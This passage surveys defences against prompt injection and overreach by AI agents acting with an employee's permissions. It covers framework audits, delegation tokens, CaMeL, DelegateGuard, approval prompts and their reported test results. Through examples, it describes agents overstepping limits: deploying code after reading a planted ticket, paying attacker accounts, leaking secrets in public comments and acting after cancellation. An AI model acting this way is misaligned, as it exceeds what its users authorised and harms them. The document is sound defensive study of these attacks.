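Developers usually build agents with a framework, a code library that runs the loop of model output and tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three check that the tool a model wants to call is on the agent's list, and they may check that the values in the call have the right form. By default, none checks whether those values are allowed for this user or this task, so a valid account number passes even if it belongs to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic calls the existing check a "capability gate", a term unrelated to capabilities in Hardy's sense.

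Developers have to add any stricter check themselves. Stripe may also run more checks on its own servers, which the audit didn't cover. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar result for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and note that none is presented as an authorization system. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, does somewhat better because it limits each token to one server, but it has no rule for narrowing access when one agent hands work to another.

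The missing check matters more when models write bad calls more often. Mellafe Zuvic summarises sandboxed tests of 27 models, in which 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average and 15 flagship models 18.9%. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the planted text crudely demanded it, and in 45.9% when the text presented it as a step in the user's own task. That comparison used one author's texts in single-turn scenarios, so the exact rates may differ in other settings.

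Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, ScopeGate, compares values with the business's approved lists and also refuses tools that aren't in the business's policy and payments above a ceiling. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in its main control test, but ten calls are too few to show how often it refuses legitimate ones. A program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

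Like any fixed list, ScopeGate's policy would still let the engineer's agent deploy to an approved server. Mellafe Zuvic also insists that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that can change a call could then change the policy too. This rules out the easiest way to adapt the list to each task, which is to let the agent write it.

### Tokens that name both the employee and the agent

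A delegation token, which names the employee and the agent separately, would let an employer refuse every deployment by an agent. That rule would stop the deployment in all three versions of the bug ticket, but it would also stop deployments the engineer had asked for.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a small program that issues a new token whenever one agent hands work to another. The new token covers only the smaller job, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires. It can never have more permissions than the old one. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

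The figure of 1.5 is the size of the job the researchers assigned in each scenario. Their test shows that the broker can enforce a narrow assignment. But the test involved no model, and nobody had to work out which permissions a request like "triage these tickets" needs, so it can't show how many tasks would fail because the token was too narrow.

The closest measurement comes from Progent, a system that enforces rules about which tools and values an agent may use. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports its results on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the task completion rate without attacks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested Progent in *AgentDyn* on longer tasks with more tools, and far fewer tasks were completed. They attribute the drop to the difficulty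 of writing accurate rules for a large set of tools, which an agent using an employee's account also has.

A model could instead choose which permissions an agent gets. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes proposals that compare the meaning of each permission with the task. Cryptography then keeps later agents from adding permissions, but it can't correct a selection that was already too broad.

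### Why a valid token doesn't prevent overreach

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. Suppose the engineer asks for a deployment on Monday and only for a summary on Tuesday, and the agent deploys on both days. The token is valid both times, and the agent asks to deploy to the same server. A check that looks only at the token and the requested action has to give the same answer on both days. Gallo proves this in general by adding a third element to each action, its history:

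```
Monday:    (deploy, server, the engineer asked for a deployment)
Tuesday:   (deploy, server, the agent read a ticket about a bug)
```

A rule can separate the two lines only if it uses some information about what led to the request. Issuing a new token for each task helps, because Tuesday's token can then reflect Tuesday's request.

Gallo also proves that a system can't be safe from confused deputies if its checks ignore history and its programs have their own authority as well as the requester's. The finance agent in the invoice example is in this position, since it could make payments no matter who asked. Taking away its authority would make it useless. Gallo therefore proposes that every step carry proof of its connection to the original request, with permissions that can only shrink from one step to the next.

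If the original request carried only the right to read invoices, the payment would fail. But the model is theoretical, with no experiments, and Gallo leaves open how to construct the proof. Gallo also acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence might misclassify an action caused by a request as self-initiated. The action would then start a new history with the agent's own permissions.

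### Limiting the agent to what the requester may do

A simpler rule uses the requester's permissions:

```
allowed = Priv(requester) ∩ Priv(agent)
```

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. This rule suits an agent that serves many people. When the junior analyst in the group chat asks about salaries, the finance chief's agent refuses, because the agent may open the file but the analyst may not. The rule should block few legitimate requests as long as each person's set includes what they may legitimately cause through a deputy, such as a bank payment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the agent no more access than the user has, and less wherever possible.

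The further cuts matter for a personal agent, because the formula allows all three deployments unless the ticket's writer counts as a requester.

David C quotes a rule that treats the writer this way, from an exchange on the social network X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". With the permissions from the bug-ticket example, the engineer's agent would be left with these:

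```
After an outsider's ticket:    { file tickets }
After a colleague's ticket:    { read mail, read tickets,
                                 file tickets, change code }
```

Neither set includes deploying. The rule also stops the deployment that nobody suggested, provided the ticket's writer has no right to deploy. Reading the ticket is enough to lower the agent's permissions, so the rule doesn't depend on determining whether the ticket caused the deployment, which Siu and colleagues call an open problem. The rule still allows some unwanted actions. For example, the colleague's ticket could lead the agent to change code, although the colleague could have done that directly.

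This restriction is likely to block many legitimate tasks. If the engineer says "fix the bug in this ticket and deploy the fix", the agent loses permission to do either once it reads the ticket, because a customer wrote it. Much of what an office agent reads comes from people with less access than its user, and a single email from a stranger would reduce its permissions to the stranger's. David C gives no figures for how many tasks would fail. The software also has to know who wrote each text, which is hard when a sender's address may be false or a colleague has pasted in a supplier's words.

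One option is to divide the work between two models. The first reads outside text but can't use tools, and the second uses tools but never sees that text.

### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no emails, tickets or web pages, and writes a short program.
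2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs to make sense of outside text, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The software tracks where each value came from and checks this before a tool uses the value.

For the engineer's request, the program might look like this:

```
ticket  = tickets.read(4127)
summary = reading_model("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
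show_to_user(summary)
```

The program doesn't contain a command to deploy, and nothing in the ticket can add one. An instruction in the ticket to deploy therefore fails, whether an outsider or a colleague wrote it, even if it completely fools the model that reads it. Each tool call in CaMeL comes from a plan based on the engineer's own words, so CaMeL takes into account who asked for the action, which an ordinary token doesn't record.

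But the ticket can still change the content of the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the message, though it can't add a recipient. Similarly, a ticket could insert a false statement that the team has approved a release, and the engineer might then deploy it by hand.

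CaMeL also relies on the planning model to interpret the request correctly. If the model plans a deployment nobody asked for, the fixed plan won't prevent it. *PACE* (2026) notes that in some systems the planner also reads descriptions of tools and similar components, which an attacker may have written.

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo understates this loss, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started, and the average task takes about three and a half steps.

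Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test harder cases. All of its 60 tasks require the agent to replan, and each includes a helpful instruction from someone other than the user, such as a checkout page that tells a customer to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent, because a plan written in advance can't include a step that the agent discovers only while working.

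*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) later compared nine defences on AgentDyn, using the open model Qwen3 235B. Six, including CaMeL, stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, while the other three completed many tasks but stopped few attacks. The researchers' own system did well on both, with 61% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. It checks where a value came from when the agent tries to use it, instead of following a fixed plan. If the user wants to reorder a shirt, for example, the product number must come from the order history and not from an advertisement in an email.

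That result is promising, but the test used one fixed wording for the attack, and Nasr and colleagues found that such tests badly overstate how well a defence works. When a document contained both necessary information and an attack, the system also relied on a model to spot the planted instructions, and attackers have learned to fool such detectors.

Summers and colleagues also found that the effect on task success depends on what happens after a refusal. Ending the task at the first violation cut success by 36.2%, and a generic warning cut it by 10.5%. When the system explained which rule the agent had broken and where it could find a valid value, success was 6.5% higher than with no defence. Unhelpful error messages may therefore cause part of the drop in task success under strict permissions.

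For the engineer, a summary is easy to plan in advance, but "fix the bug in this ticket" isn't, because the ticket determines which files the agent has to change. Much of an employee's work is like the bug fix.

### DelegateGuard and permissions for one task

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, try to write the assignment down as a permission. Their system gives an agent an unforgeable capability, much like Hardy's, but limits it to a purpose as well as to certain data and actions. A monitor outside the model checks each action against it. For the engineer's request, the permission might contain:

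```
holder:        the engineer's agent
purpose:       summarise ticket 4127
data:          the text of the ticket
operations:    read, transform, transmit
destinations:  reply to the engineer
passing on:    not allowed
```

If the monitor controls deployments too, all three versions of the bug ticket fail, because deploying isn't among the permitted operations, whatever the agent's reason for trying it. When an agent is allowed to pass work on, the next agent's permission can only be narrower. If the engineer cancels the task, every permission derived from it ends.

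DelegateGuard comes closer than the other remedies to enforcing the assignment, but someone still has to define what the assignment permits. A trusted program, called an adapter, issues the permission, and DelegateGuard doesn't infer what a user wants from free text. In the prototype, the adapter uses a template for each known kind of task, so a template for "work on tickets" that included deployment would let all three deployments through.

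Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the effects of mistakes in setting permissions. With the correct permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside destination for convenience, 30 succeeded. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out the right to transmit data, instead blocked all 45 legitimate actions.

They also ran complete workflows with scripted agents and compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences:

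| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels that control where data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On these figures, DelegateGuard is no better than a fixed list, which is much easier to build. In ten additional cases, an agent either continued after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list allowed them all. In a test with a small language model and several turns of conversation, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

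The perfect completion rate isn't comparable with CaMeL's 77% because it comes from only five workflows, each with one known legitimate destination. The researchers wrote permissions to fit those workflows, whereas an office assistant gets requests that no template covers.

### The leak that permissions can't stop

All nine of those leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. This weakness isn't specific to DelegateGuard. In Proposition 1, the researchers prove that a monitor that checks neither the content of a message nor the amount of data in it can't stop a leak to an authorised destination that outsiders can see.

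To prove this, suppose the monitor allows an agent to post a harmless comment, such as "this function needs a test". The agent then posts the details of a secret security flaw to the same place, with the same stated purpose and labels. Everything the monitor checks is the same, so it has to allow the second comment too, and anyone who can see the page can read the secret. Gallo's argument about Monday and Tuesday has the same form, except that the monitor lacks the history of the request instead of the content.

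In a wider test with three more workflows of this kind, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, no leaks remained.

The engineer's agent runs into this problem if its job is to answer the customer on the ticket. Suppose it needs the engineer's notes to write the answer, and the notes also describe a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. A line in the ticket could get the agent to include the flaw in its reply. The permission would correctly allow the agent to reply, since the engineer asked for that, but it wouldn't stop the reply from disclosing a flaw the engineer didn't want to share.

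Stopping it requires a check on content. The crude output monitor in the table prevented every leak, but it also blocked four out of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the same protected data to people who were allowed to have it. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of control, with the content check reserved for destinations that outsiders can see. This would block fewer legitimate tasks, but the check would still have to distinguish a good reply from a bad one.

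### The bug ticket under each remedy

The engineer has asked only for a summary, and the agent tries to deploy:

| Remedy | Outsider's ticket says to deploy | Colleague's ticket says to deploy | Nobody says to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the tool is on the agent's list | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| List of approved servers | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| Token naming both, with the engineer's full permissions | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
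| Only what the engineer and the agent may both do | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| Only what the ticket's writer may do | fails | fails | fails if the writer may not deploy |
| CaMeL | fails | fails | fails unless the plan included it |
| DelegateGuard, with permission only to summarise | fails | fails | fails |

A narrowed token would work as well as DelegateGuard if it allowed only reading the ticket. None of these remedies guarantees that the summary is true.

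### Where asking the employee helps

An employer can also have the software ask the employee for approval before certain actions. An engineer who asked only for a summary and sees "Deploy version 2.3 to the live server?" can easily answer no, and the answer is the same for all three tickets. Zhang and colleagues found less overreach in runs where agents had consulted the user first. Those agents chose when to ask, but an employer can have the software ask before every deployment, so that the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

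Asking the employee to approve an action works best when the action is rare, hard to undo and easy to compare with what the employee wanted. It works less well for coding. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hijacked coding agent could avoid asking permission to install a malicious package by adding a line of code that needs it. The program would then fail to run, and the engineer would install the package to fix it.

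Exactly what the employee approves also matters. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, lets untrusted content drive a sensitive action only if the user has authorised the exact value involved. An accountant would have to authorise the account number, not just a payment to the supplier. But *PerMIT* acknowledges that what people see on screen can influence what they type next. If a false summary shows the attacker's account number and the accountant copies it into the request, the system treats it as the accountant's own instruction.

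An approval can also last too long. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined the code of eight agents and found that they turn a user's approvals into rules for later use. In one case, approving a command that used chmod, a program that changes who may access a file, created a stored rule for chmod. A similar rule for deployments would let an approval given on Monday cover an unwanted deployment on Tuesday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions a proposal to tie each approval to a standard description of the operation instead.

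Too many questions or refusals are also risky. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that people tired of wrong refusals may switch off the check or give the agent broader permissions. So it makes sense to let the software decide the clear cases and ask the user only about the rest. *PACE* describes RTBAS, a system that asks the user only when its automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe.

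DelegateGuard could work in a similar way, because its monitor records why it blocked an action, and the software could include that reason when asking the user for approval. The engineer's agent would start with permission to write a summary. If it then tried to deploy a fix, the monitor would block it, and the engineer could approve a single deployment of that version to that server. An agent running overnight could not deploy the fix until the engineer came in and approved it.
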